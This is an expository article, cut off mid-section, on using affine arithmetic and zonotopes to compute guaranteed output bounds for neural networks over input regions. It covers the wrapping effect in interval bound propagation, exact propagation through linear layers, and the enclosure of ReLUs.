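# Affine arithmetic for bounding neural network outputs over input regions

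## Why do intervals give poor output bounds?

Affine arithmetic calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. For a neural network, it gives guaranteed limits on the outputs for all inputs in a chosen region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most one percent in each pixel. Engineers want such limits because a small change to an input can change a network's answer. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a self-driving car that may miss a slightly vandalized stop sign. An older and simpler method keeps a separate interval for each number in the network. It is fast, but its limits are often too wide to prove anything, and affine arithmetic is an attempt to tighten them.

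### Networks, regions and margins

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. The layer turns an input vector x into f(Ax + b), which becomes the input of the next layer. A very common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

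The last linear layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. Many classifiers also apply softmax, which turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities exp(zᵢ)/(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)). Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes the predicted class.

The input region is a box with centre x and radius r, containing all inputs whose i-th coordinate lies within rᵢ of xᵢ. Often every rᵢ equals the same small number ε. A margin is the logit of the correct class minus that of a rival class. If every margin stays positive over the whole box, the classification cannot change inside it, and the class is certified.

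Testing many inputs does not prove that a network classifies every input in a region correctly. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) gives the example of a digit classifier and an image of an eight. A gradient-guided search with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no misclassified image within ε = 0.1 of the original, but an exhaustive search of the same region found one that the network classified as a two.

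Certification therefore needs a sound bound, one that no input in the region can violate. A sound bound can still be too loose to help. If the true minimum of a margin is 1, then −3 is a sound lower bound, but it doesn't show that the margin is always positive. A verification method is complete if it always determines whether the class can change within the region. Albarghouthi's textbook contrasts complete methods, which solve a system of constraints that describes the network exactly, with approximate methods, which push a simple enclosing set through the layers. Intervals and affine arithmetic are both approximate. A positive lower bound on every margin proves that the class cannot change, but a negative bound leaves the question open.

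### Why not compute the exact range?

Once the on/off state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds its extreme values quickly. But if N ReLUs can be either on or off within the input region, there may be up to 2ᴺ combinations to check.

No one knows a fast way to compute exact output bounds for every network. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that deciding whether some input in a given region leads to an output in a given target set is NP-complete. Their proof repairs gaps in an argument that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. NP-complete problems are a large family of equally hard problems, and no known algorithm solves any of them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

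The hardness proof translates 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part clauses, into a network with one hidden layer. Each of the n variables becomes an input between 0 and 1, with the two endpoints representing the truth values. A pair of ReLUs computes |xᵢ − 1/2| for each input, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at 0 and 1, so the output can reach n/2 only if every input is at an endpoint. One more ReLU per clause subtracts a penalty unless the clause holds. The output can then reach n/2 exactly when the clauses can all be satisfied, so computing the exact maximum over the input box would solve 3SAT.

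Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification stays NP-complete even for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer. Approximation with a guarantee is also hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) considered the smallest input change that flips the class, measured as the sum of the sizes of the changes to all coordinates. They showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

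These are worst-case results, and a trained image classifier need not resemble a network that encodes a logic problem. Sälzer and Lange also point out that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, so a small region that leaves few ReLUs undecided can be manageable. But unless P = NP, a fast sound method has to be loose on some networks. The practical questions are how loose it is on the networks people use and whether that looseness is avoidable.

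### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation of any sound method in common use. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer.

For a linear layer, suppose the inputs lie in a box with centre x and radius r. The i-th output is bᵢ plus the sum of Aᵢⱼ times the j-th input. Its largest value occurs when each input sits at the end of its interval that matches the sign of its weight, so the output can move away from its central value by at most the sum of |Aᵢⱼ|rⱼ. In matrix form:

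- new centre: Ax + b
- new radius: |A|r, where |A| is the matrix A with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

For a ReLU with input between l and u, the output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), because ReLU never decreases. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

Each of these steps, taken alone, returns the smallest box that contains its result. The trouble comes from chaining them. A small network from Bollig's notes makes this visible. It has three ReLUs and computes the larger of two numbers:

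max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

If both inputs range over [0, 1], so does the true output. The linear layer gives the intervals [−1, 1], [0, 1] and [−1, 0] for the three neurons, and the ReLUs turn these into [0, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 0]. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives [0, 2], twice the true width. An output of 2 would require both x₁ − x₂ = 1, which means x₂ = 0, and x₂ = 1. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as a general fault of IBP, which admits combinations of neuron values that are possible individually but that the network can never produce together.

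### Forgotten dependence

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes two causes of looseness in interval calculations, one of which is the dependency problem. If x lies in [0, 1], interval subtraction gives x − x the range [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. This happens because the subtraction rule uses only the endpoints of the two intervals, not the fact that both represent the same quantity.

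Intervals can give loose bounds on the margin between two logits because they do not record how the logits depend on the same hidden values. Suppose the correct class has logit h + 1 and its rival has logit h, where h is a hidden value in [0, 5]. The margin is always 1. However, the separate intervals for the logits are [1, 6] and [0, 5], and subtracting the highest rival value from the lowest correct value gives a lower bound of −4. Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss by merging the margin with the last linear layer. They subtract the two rows of weights before inserting the intervals, so h cancels. This does not recover dependence that arose in earlier layers, because only separate intervals for the hidden values reach the last layer.

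### Wrapping

The other cause is that intervals can only describe boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Rotating the square of all points whose two coordinates lie between −1 and 1 by 45 degrees gives a diamond with its corners on the axes, at distance √2 from the centre. The smallest such box around the diamond extends √2 from the centre along each axis and has twice the area of the square.

A second 45-degree rotation returns the true set to its original position, a square with radius 1. IBP, however, starts this step from the box around the diamond, and rotating and boxing that larger square gives radius 2. The interval bounds are now twice as wide as they should be, and after eight rotations, a full turn, they are 16 times as wide. This growth, caused by replacing a tilted set with an axis-aligned box at every step, is called the wrapping effect. For a rotation by an angle θ, the growth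 factor per step is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*. This factor is largest at 45 degrees.

Wrapping is closely related to forgotten dependence. The diamond's tilt is a dependence between its coordinates, because when one is near √2, the other must be near 0. Wrapping differs in that it compounds, since each step starts from the previous enclosure.

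When a box of radius r passes through a linear layer A₁ and then A₂, the smallest box around the final set has radius |A₂A₁|r, but IBP computes |A₂||A₁|r. Each entry of A₂A₁ sums the contributions of all paths from one input to one output, and contributions of opposite sign cancel. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so nothing cancels. For linear recurrences, where each state is a matrix times the previous state plus a new input, Xie and Alanwar show that boxes lose no precision exactly when taking absolute values before or after multiplying gives the same radius at every step. Diagonal matrices and matrices without negative entries meet this condition and so avoid wrapping, but a typical weight matrix has entries of both signs.

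Intervals can grow rapidly even when the true values settle. Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, studies a simple signal filter in which each new value is 1.8 times the last one, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a small uncertain input. In ordinary arithmetic the values settle near 14, but the interval around them has width 0.1 at the first step, 117 at the tenth and about 10³³ at the hundredth. Growth under repeated multiplication by a matrix depends on its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. The filter's matrix has a spectral radius of about 0.95, so real disturbances die out. Interval widths depend instead on the matrix formed by taking the absolute value of each entry. Its spectral radius is about 2.2, so the intervals more than double at each step.

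Intervals can also give poor bounds for nonlinear networks. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM-type recurrent network with two hidden units, in which the effect of any disturbance fades over time. However small the input uncertainty, the interval bounds on the hidden state grow until their width is at least 0.94. The cause is again a weight matrix with both positive and negative entries.

### How fast do the intervals grow with depth?

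In *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) study a case simple enough to calculate, a stack of linear layers that each multiply by a random n × n orthogonal matrix. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects space and preserves all lengths, so no layer amplifies a disturbance. The network also has no ReLUs, so any excess width in the bounds is due to wrapping alone.

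Start from the box in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. By the rule for linear layers, the new radius of coordinate i is the sum of the absolute values in row i of the matrix. A row of a random orthogonal matrix is a random vector of length 1. Its n squared entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has size about 1/√n. For large n the entries behave almost like draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, whose average absolute value is √(2/π)/√n. Summing n of them gives a mean row sum of about

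n · √(2/π)/√n = √(2n/π).

In a wide layer all the row sums lie close to this mean, so the new box is again nearly a cube, larger by a factor of √(2n/π). Each later layer multiplies the radius by the same factor, so after k layers IBP gives a radius of about (√(2n/π))ᵏ. But a product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so the whole stack is a single rotation or reflection, and the smallest box around the true output set is only √(2n/π) times as wide as the input box.

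For layers of width n = 100 the factor is about 8:

| Layers | Radius of the true box | Radius from IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 510 |
| 4 | 8 | 4,100 |
| 5 | 8 | 32,000 |

After five layers the interval bounds are about 4,000 times too wide, even though one matrix product gives the exact answer for this network. Krukowski and colleagues chose orthogonal matrices partly because they are a natural way to initialise a deep network. The figures do not apply directly to a trained classifier, because training moves the weights away from that starting point and ReLUs that are off for the whole region pass on no width. A network can even be trained so that its intervals stay tight. But the same mechanism applies to trained networks, and the loss still multiplies from layer to layer.

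### An old problem from differential equations

Numerical analysts knew about the wrapping effect long before anyone verified neural networks. To compute guaranteed bounds on the solution of a differential equation, a program advances a set of possible states through many small time steps. If it encloses the set in a box after every step, the box grows even when the true solutions stay close together. Krukowski and colleagues note that shorter steps worsen the effect because the program boxes the set more often.

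Ramon Moore described the effect in 1966, and the contracting recurrence that Xie and Alanwar use as an illustration is a scaled version of one of his examples. The recurrence's matrix shrinks every vector by about 15 percent per step, yet the interval bounds grow by a factor approaching 1.2 per step. Arnold Neumaier analysed the effect in 1993 and considered ellipsoids as an alternative to boxes. Rudolf Lohner's remedy, published in 1992, was to rotate the coordinate axes with the solution, so that the enclosing box tilts with the set it encloses. But in Revol's experiments with 10 × 10 matrices, Lohner's method also diverged after more than 30 or 40 iterations.

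In a neural network, each layer corresponds to a time step in the classical account of the wrapping effect. Krukowski and colleagues point out that the number of coordinates changes from layer to layer and that ReLU has a kink, whereas the classical methods expect a smooth function. They call the effect previously unexplored in neural networks, but *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* had discussed it two years earlier. To reduce it, they prefer affine arithmetic, which writes every neuron as a formula in shared unknowns and can therefore represent a tilted set without enclosing it in an upright box.

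## How do affine forms carry a set through linear layers without loss?

An affine form is a quantity written as a centre plus a weighted sum of unknowns:

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ.

The coefficients x₀, …, xₙ are known numbers. Each noise symbol εᵢ is an unknown between −1 and 1 that stands for one source of uncertainty. The noise symbols vary independently, so together they range over the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ. Affine forms come from Comba and Stolfi (1993), *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*.

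Affine forms can give tighter bounds than intervals when several quantities share a noise symbol. A single affine form describes a range no better than an interval does. Suppose x = 5 + ε₁ and y = 5 − ε₁. Both range over [4, 6], but y falls as x rises, so their sum is always 10. Two intervals would only show that the sum lies between 8 and 12.

Affine arithmetic is sound because, at every point in the calculation, some single choice of values for the noise symbols makes every affine form equal to the true value of its quantity (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003, *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*). For each input in the region, such a choice makes the affine forms of all neurons equal to the values the network computes. A bound that holds for every choice therefore holds for every input.

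### From a box to affine forms and back

The calculation starts by turning the input box into affine forms. An input between l and u becomes its midpoint plus its half-width times a new noise symbol:

(l + u)/2 + ((u − l)/2)·εᵢ.

For example, a pixel between 0.3 and 0.5 becomes 0.4 + 0.1ε₁. Each input needs its own symbol, because two pixels that shared a symbol could only rise and fall together, and the forms would miss most of the box. A 28 × 28 greyscale image needs 784 symbols if every pixel can vary.

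To get back from an affine form to an interval, add up the absolute values of the coefficients. The quantity ranges from

x₀ − (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) to x₀ + (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

An affine form reaches the upper end of its interval when every symbol with a positive coefficient equals 1 and every symbol with a negative coefficient equals −1. The symbols are independent, so they can all take these values at once, and no smaller interval contains every value of the form. For example, 10 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄ ranges over [6, 14].

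Converting an affine form to an interval loses the information about which symbols it shares with other forms. A program can compute the interval at any time to inspect a neuron's range, but it has to continue the calculation with the affine forms.

### The shape of a zonotope

Several affine forms together describe a set of points, with one coordinate per form. This set is a zonotope. Comba and Stolfi give the example

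x = 10 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄
y = 20 − 3ε₁ + ε₃ + 4ε₄.

Taken separately, x lies in [6, 14] and y in [12, 28], which gives a rectangle with area 128. But x and y share ε₁ and ε₄, and each has opposite signs in x and y, so a high x tends to go with a low y. The possible pairs (x, y) fill a tilted octagon with area 64, half that of the rectangle.

Albarghouthi builds a zonotope one noise symbol at a time. For the pair (2 + ε₁, 3 + ε₁ + ε₂), setting both symbols to zero gives the point (2, 3). Letting ε₁ vary stretches the point into a line segment from (1, 2) to (3, 4). Letting ε₂ vary as well slides the segment up and down by 1, sweeping out a parallelogram. Each further symbol sweeps the existing shape along another segment. In the plane, every symbol with a new direction adds a pair of parallel sides, so four such symbols give the octagon above.

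A zonotope can also be seen as the shadow of a cube, possibly one with many more dimensions than the zonotope itself. Two properties follow from this:

- It is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The cube is convex, and an affine map sends line segments to line segments.
- It is symmetric about its centre. Reversing the sign of every noise symbol moves a point to the opposite side of the centre, at the same distance.

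A triangle is convex but has no centre of symmetry, so it is not a zonotope. In three or more dimensions, each face of a zonotope must also have a centre of symmetry.

These restrictions make a zonotope easy to compute with. With 100 noise symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to set every symbol to −1 or 1, but finding the range of a coordinate takes about 100 additions. Albarghouthi notes that for a general convex polyhedron, finding the range of one coordinate means solving a linear program.

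### From computer graphics to neural networks

Comba and Stolfi wanted to find which parts of space a curved surface passes through. A program can divide space into cells, bound the function that defines the surface over each cell, and discard the cell if the bounds exclude zero. In a two-dimensional test, they looked for a curve that entered 66 of the smallest cells. Interval arithmetic needed 847 evaluations and wrongly kept 180 empty cells, while affine arithmetic needed 451 and wrongly kept 4.

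Later papers, including *Affine Arithmetic* (de Figueiredo and Stolfi, 2004), presented the method as a general tool for numerical calculation. It was well known as a way to reduce the wrapping effect by the time *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic* (Rump and Kashiwagi, 2015) described an implementation in INTLAB, a software package for calculations with guaranteed error bounds.

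Meanwhile, researchers in program analysis took up the same idea. Fluctuat, a tool that the French atomic energy commission has developed since 2001, writes each variable of a C or Ada program as a linear expression in noise symbols, mainly to study the program's floating-point calculations. Tools of this type use abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. This requires an abstract domain, a family of shapes for describing the sets, together with a rule for each operation in the program. Albarghouthi credits Antoine Girard with introducing the zonotope domain in 2005, for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches.

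According to the same textbook, *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to use zonotopes to verify neural networks. Its analyser, also called AI2, treats a network as a program whose instructions are its layers. Unlike earlier sound analysers, it could handle convolutional networks, the usual type for images. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) kept the zonotopes but replaced AI2's slow and imprecise rule for ReLU. They chose affine arithmetic because it is fast and is exact on the linear parts of a network.

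### How shared symbols cancel

A small example from Krukowski and colleagues shows the advantage over intervals. Let x, y and z each lie between −1 and 1, and let

A = 1 + x + 2y
B = 1 − x − 2y + z.

Interval arithmetic gives A the range [−2, 4] and B the range [−3, 5], so A + B gets the range [−5, 9]. Affine arithmetic treats x, y and z as noise symbols and adds the coefficients of each symbol separately. The x and y terms cancel:

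A + B = 2 + z,

which lies in [1, 3]. This is the true range, and the interval result is seven times as wide.

Simplifying the formula by hand before inserting the intervals would give the same answer. In a network, however, a neuron in the fifth layer depends on the inputs through a very large number of paths. Affine arithmetic does the simplification automatically, because each affine form has one coefficient per symbol, which is the signed sum of the contributions from all paths.

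Affine forms give tighter bounds than intervals when contributions from the same noise symbol have opposite signs and partly cancel. Take x = 1 + 2ε₁ + 3ε₂ and y = ε₁ + ε₂, a pair that Albarghouthi uses to illustrate the rule for linear functions. Then 3x + 2y = 3 + 8ε₁ + 11ε₂ has the range [−16, 22], and intervals give the same range because all contributions have the same sign. But 3x − 2y = 3 + 4ε₁ + 7ε₂ has the range [−8, 14], while intervals still give [−16, 22] because they miss the cancellation.

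### Why linear layers are exact

The general argument is short. Put the centres of all affine forms into a vector c and the other coefficients into a matrix G, with one row per neuron and one column per noise symbol. The columns are the generators of the zonotope

Z = {c + Gε : every εᵢ lies between −1 and 1}.

A linear layer sends each point z to Wz + b, where W is its weight matrix and b its bias vector. It turns the zonotope Z, with centre c and generator matrix G, into the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG, with no points added or missing.

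To prove this, take any point of Z. It equals c + Gε for some ε in the cube, and the layer sends it to

W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε.

This point belongs to the new zonotope, so the new zonotope contains every possible output. Conversely, any point of the new zonotope has the form (Wc + b) + (WG)ε for some ε in the cube. The layer produces this point from c + Gε, which belongs to Z, so every point of the new zonotope is a possible output. The two sets are therefore equal, even if W is not square or invertible.

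The rule for linear layers also gives slightly more than equality of sets, because the same ε describes a point before and after the layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) states the rule in this stronger form. Fixing the values of some noise symbols selects a slice of the original set, and the new affine forms with the same values fixed describe exactly the outputs for that slice. For example, setting ε₁ = 1 in the output forms of a linear network gives its outputs for all images in which the first pixel is as bright as the region allows.

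The same rule applies at each layer in a sequence of linear layers. An input box with radius r has the generator matrix diag(r). After layers A₁ and A₂, the generator matrix is A₂A₁ diag(r), and summing the absolute values in each row gives |A₂A₁|r, the radius of the smallest box around the true output set. Affine arithmetic takes absolute values only once, when a range is needed, whereas IBP takes them after every layer. Comba and Stolfi had already noted that any chain of affine operations gives the true range, apart from rounding errors.

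A linear layer also needs no new noise symbols. If two uncertain inputs feed a layer with 1,000 neurons, the generator matrix grows to 1,000 rows but keeps its two columns.

A linear layer computes the exact image of the zonotope that enters it. If an earlier ReLU made that zonotope too large, the layer maps the impossible points along with the possible ones and can't remove the earlier error.

### Convolutions, pooling and skip connections

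The same proof covers several operations that may not look like matrix multiplication. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Gehr and colleagues rewrite this as an ordinary linear layer. In their example, a 2 × 2 filter applied to a 4 × 4 image produces 3 × 3 = 9 outputs. With the 16 pixels written as one vector, the filter becomes a matrix with 9 rows and 16 columns. The first row has the four filter weights in columns 1, 2, 5 and 6, which correspond to the top left 2 × 2 block of pixels, and zeros elsewhere. Each other row has the same four weights in different columns.

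A program can apply the convolution without building this large, mostly zero matrix. It can treat the centre and each generator as images and run the ordinary convolution on them, adding the bias only for the centre.

Average pooling, which replaces a block of pixels by its mean, is also a weighted sum and therefore exact. Batch normalisation in a trained network is exact too, because it multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds another. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a block, is not linear, because different inputs in the region can have their maximum at different pixels.

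Residual networks contain skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Suppose a value x = ε₁ enters a block that computes −x/2. The sum is x/2, with the range [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic treats x and −x/2 as unrelated and gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times too wide. With affine forms, a skip connection adds two sets of coefficients. This addition is exact even if the block contains ReLUs, although the ReLUs may already have made the bounds on the block's output too wide.

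### The margin

Each margin is a linear function of the logits, so affine arithmetic can compute it like one more linear layer. If the correct class has centre cₚ and coefficients Gₚⱼ, and the rival has centre c_q and coefficients G_qⱼ, the smallest margin over the zonotope is

(cₚ − c_q) − (|Gₚ₁ − G_q₁| + … + |Gₚₙ − G_qₙ|).

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the general version of this formula in *From Points to Sets*. The exact minimum of any linear function wᵀz + d over a zonotope with center c and generators gⱼ is wᵀc + d minus the sum of |wᵀgⱼ| over all generators.

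In the earlier example, the logits h + 1 and h, with h in [0, 5], become 3.5 + 2.5ε₁ and 2.5 + 2.5ε₁. The ε₁ terms cancel in the subtraction, so the difference is exactly 1. Affine forms also account for dependence that arose in earlier layers, which IBP cannot do even when it merges the margin with the last layer.

According to the formula, the margin is smallest when each symbol equals 1 or −1, whichever makes its term negative. If the network has only linear layers, these values correspond to the input with the smallest margin in the region. Once ReLUs have added symbols for approximation errors, these values may not correspond to any input.

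Wu and colleagues use the minimum of a linear function over a zonotope to steer a drone with a hanging load through a gate. A neural network compresses the drone's state, and linear functions of the compressed state indicate whether the drone is safe. The drone passed without collision in all five trials when the controller checked the worst case over a zonotope of possible states, and in one of five when it checked only the estimated state. The experiment was small, and the errors in the learned model of the drone's motion were too large for a formal safety guarantee.

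### The rotated square again

Affine forms remove the wrapping effect in the example of the rotated square. Start with the square (ε₁, ε₂), where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

((ε₁ − ε₂)/√2, (ε₁ + ε₂)/√2).

Each coordinate now ranges from −√2 to √2, the exact range for the diamond. A second rotation gives (−ε₂, ε₁), and both coordinates are back between −1 and 1, whereas IBP gave radius 2 here. After eight rotations, the affine forms are (ε₁, ε₂) again. Affine arithmetic also gives the true radius at every depth for the stack of random orthogonal layers.

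### A running example

A network with two inputs will serve as an example for the following sections. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so their affine forms are simply ε₁ and ε₂. The first linear layer computes

z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ + 1
z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂ + 1.

The output set has centre (1, 1) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each output value ranges over [−1, 3]. Athavale and colleagues illustrate their method with the same weights but without adding 1 to each output, and their layer also turns a square into a diamond.

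Here the diamond has corners at (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Its area is 8, while the box that IBP would use has area 16. The box contains the point (3, 3), for example, but z₁ = 3 requires ε₂ = 1 and z₂ = 3 requires ε₂ = −1. A further linear layer would make the difference visible:

| Quantity | Affine form | Range | Range from IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 + ε₁ + ε₂ | [−1, 3] | [−1, 3] |
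| z₂ | 1 + ε₁ − ε₂ | [−1, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| z₁ + z₂ | 2 + 2ε₁ | [0, 4] | [−2, 6] |
| z₁ − z₂ | 2ε₂ | [−2, 2] | [−4, 4] |

The affine forms are exact up to this point. But z₁ and z₂ can each be negative or positive, so a ReLU applied to either may be on or off.

### Which input regions fit exactly?

The exactness of linear layers is most useful when the input region is itself a zonotope. The usual region, in which each pixel may change by at most ε, is a box. Every box is a zonotope, so affine forms can represent this region exactly.

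Zonotopes can also represent some changes in brightness. Gehr and colleagues study an attack that brightens an image's nearly white pixels. In one image of an eight, 84 pixels have values above 0.915, where 1 is white, and each may take any value from its original up to 1. With 64-bit numbers, this allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images, far too many to test, but a single zonotope with one symbol per bright pixel describes them all exactly. They used AI2 to prove, in one run, that a convolutional network classifies all of these images as an eight.

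If every pixel in an image becomes lighter or darker by the same amount, one noise symbol is enough. With a shift of at most δ, pixel i becomes xᵢ + δε₁, and the region is a line segment in the space of images. A box around this segment would let every pixel change independently. For a neuron with weights wᵢ, the true radius of the weighted sum is δ|w₁ + … + wₙ|, but the box gives δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which can be much larger if the weights have mixed signs. The representation is no longer exact if the shift pushes some pixels beyond black or white, since their values then stay at the limit.

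Other regions have to be enclosed in a zonotope before the calculation starts, which costs some precision. Gehr and colleagues give an example with just four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a linear layer whose first output is 2x₁ − x₂. The task is to prove that this output is never below −2. Its true minimum is −1. The smallest box around the points gives a lower bound of −3, so the proof fails. The hexagon

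(1 + ε₁/2 + ε₂/2, 2 + ε₁/2 + ε₃/2)

also contains all four points and gives a lower bound of −2, which is just good enough. The smallest convex polyhedron around the points would give the true minimum, but polyhedra are more expensive to calculate with.

Round regions are a more important case because researchers often limit the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, which makes the region a ball. A zonotope with finitely many symbols has flat faces, so it cannot be a ball. The smallest axis-aligned box around the ball gives loose bounds in high dimensions. For a ball of radius r, a neuron's true range has radius r times the square root of the sum of its squared weights, but the box gives r times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For an image with 784 pixels and weights of equal size, the box's range is 28 times as wide as the true one.

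Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, introduced multi-norm zonotopes for such regions. These have a second group of noise symbols, which must satisfy a joint limit instead of separate ones. For a Euclidean ball, the squares of these symbols add up to at most 1. For a region that limits the total change over all coordinates, the absolute values add up to at most 1. (In three dimensions this second region is an octahedron, and its triangular faces show that it is not an ordinary zonotope.)

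Linear layers remain exact for multi-norm zonotopes, because the proof above doesn't depend on the noise symbols filling a cube. Only the formula for computing a range changes. Symbols in a Euclidean ball contribute the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients to the range's half-width, and symbols with a limit on the sum of their absolute values contribute their largest absolute coefficient.

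### Doubletons

Affine forms are not the only representation that avoids wrapping in linear layers. Krukowski and colleagues also adapted doubletons, which come from programs that compute guaranteed solutions of differential equations. A doubleton is a set of the form

{x + Cr + Qq},

where x is a fixed vector, C and Q are fixed matrices, and the vectors r and q range over two boxes that contain zero. The term Cr describes how the set depends linearly on the original uncertainty. The term Qq collects the errors that have arisen along the way.

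A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b changes a doubleton's vector x to Wx + b and its matrices C and Q to WC and WQ. The result is exact because the layer is affine and the two boxes stay the same. Every doubleton is also a zonotope, since its two boxes together can be shifted and rescaled into the noise cube.

When a nonlinear function introduces new errors, affine arithmetic gives each one its own noise symbol, so the affine forms grow longer. Doubleton arithmetic instead merges the new errors with the old ones into a new box for q, which limits the size of the representation. Drawing a new box can cause some wrapping. To keep this small, the program chooses a new matrix Q whose columns are oriented to fit the set, as in Lohner's method for differential equations. Doubletons require repeated multiplication of large, full matrices, which makes them much slower than affine forms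 on large networks.

### Uncertain weights

So far, the inputs have been uncertain but the weights have been fixed. An uncertain bias would cause no difficulty, because it only adds another term with a noise symbol. Uncertain weights are different. Suppose a weight is 2 + 0.1ε₁ and the neuron value it multiplies is 1 + 0.5ε₂. The product is

2 + 0.1ε₁ + ε₂ + 0.05ε₁ε₂.

The last term contains a product of two noise symbols, so this is no longer an affine form. The simplest fix is to replace ε₁ε₂ with a new noise symbol ε₃. The result is still sound, because the product of two numbers between −1 and 1 also lies between −1 and 1. But the calculation then treats ε₃ as independent of ε₁ and ε₂, even though they determine it.

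Replacing a nonlinear term with a new symbol often loses little precision. Comba and Stolfi consider x(10 − x) for x in [4, 6], whose true range is [24, 25]. Interval arithmetic gives [16, 36]. With x = 5 + ε₁, the product is 25 − ε₁², and replacing the square with a new symbol gives [24, 26]. Halving the variation in x makes the squared term a quarter as large, while the interval result remains at least about 20 times as wide as the true range. In a network with many layers, however, the uncertain weights of each layer multiply values that already contain errors from earlier layers.

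Analog neural networks, which calculate with electric currents, have uncertain weights because small variations in manufacturing change them from one chip to the next. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) model each weight as a polynomial of degree up to three in two properties of the transistors, plus a small error. They carry the resulting sets through the network as polynomial zonotopes, which keep products and powers of noise symbols as separate terms. A term such as 0.05ε₁ε₂ can then stay as it is, and the weights of different layers can depend on the same transistor properties.

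For a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, computing the output sets took about 3 seconds per image, compared with more than 23 hours for 1,000 simulations of the circuit. The sets contained 99.5 percent of the simulated outputs. They do not cover every possible chip, because the model limits the two transistor properties to three standard deviations from their normal values.

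Larger variations also made the images much harder to verify. The network classified 93 of 100 test images correctly without any variations. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues could verify 81 of the images for variations of up to one standard deviation, but only 28 for variations of up to three.

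## How is a ReLU enclosed, and what is lost?

In the running example, z₁ and z₂ both range over [−1, 3], so each ReLU is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Affine arithmetic cannot represent such a ReLU exactly, so it encloses the function's bent graph in a strip between two parallel lines. The slope of the strip determines how much precision is lost.

### Three cases

Before each ReLU, the program converts the affine form of the ReLU's input x to an interval [l, u]. There are then three cases:

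- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is on for the whole region. Its output equals its input, so the program copies the affine form.
- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is off for the whole region, and the output is the constant 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and the program has to enclose its output.

The first two cases are exact and need no new noise symbols. If the inputs of the running example ranged only over [−0.4, 0.4], z₁ and z₂ would both lie in [0.2, 1.8]. Both ReLUs would then be on, so the network would be linear over the region and all bounds would be exact.

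No affine form in the existing noise symbols can equal the output of an unstable ReLU. The form would have to equal the input x wherever x is positive. Two affine functions that agree on a full-dimensional part of the noise cube agree on the whole cube, so the form would have to be x itself. But x is negative on another part of the cube, where the ReLU outputs 0.

When l < 0 < u, adding noise symbols cannot make the enclosure of a ReLU exact. The pairs (x, ReLU(x)) form a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). Zonotopes are convex, so any zonotope that contains this line also contains the straight segment from (l, 0) to (u, u), and ReLU produces none of the points between the segment's ends. The smallest convex set that contains the bent line is the triangle with corners at those three points. Every zonotope has a centre of symmetry and a triangle does not, so the enclosure has to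 be larger than the triangle.

### The strip with the smallest area

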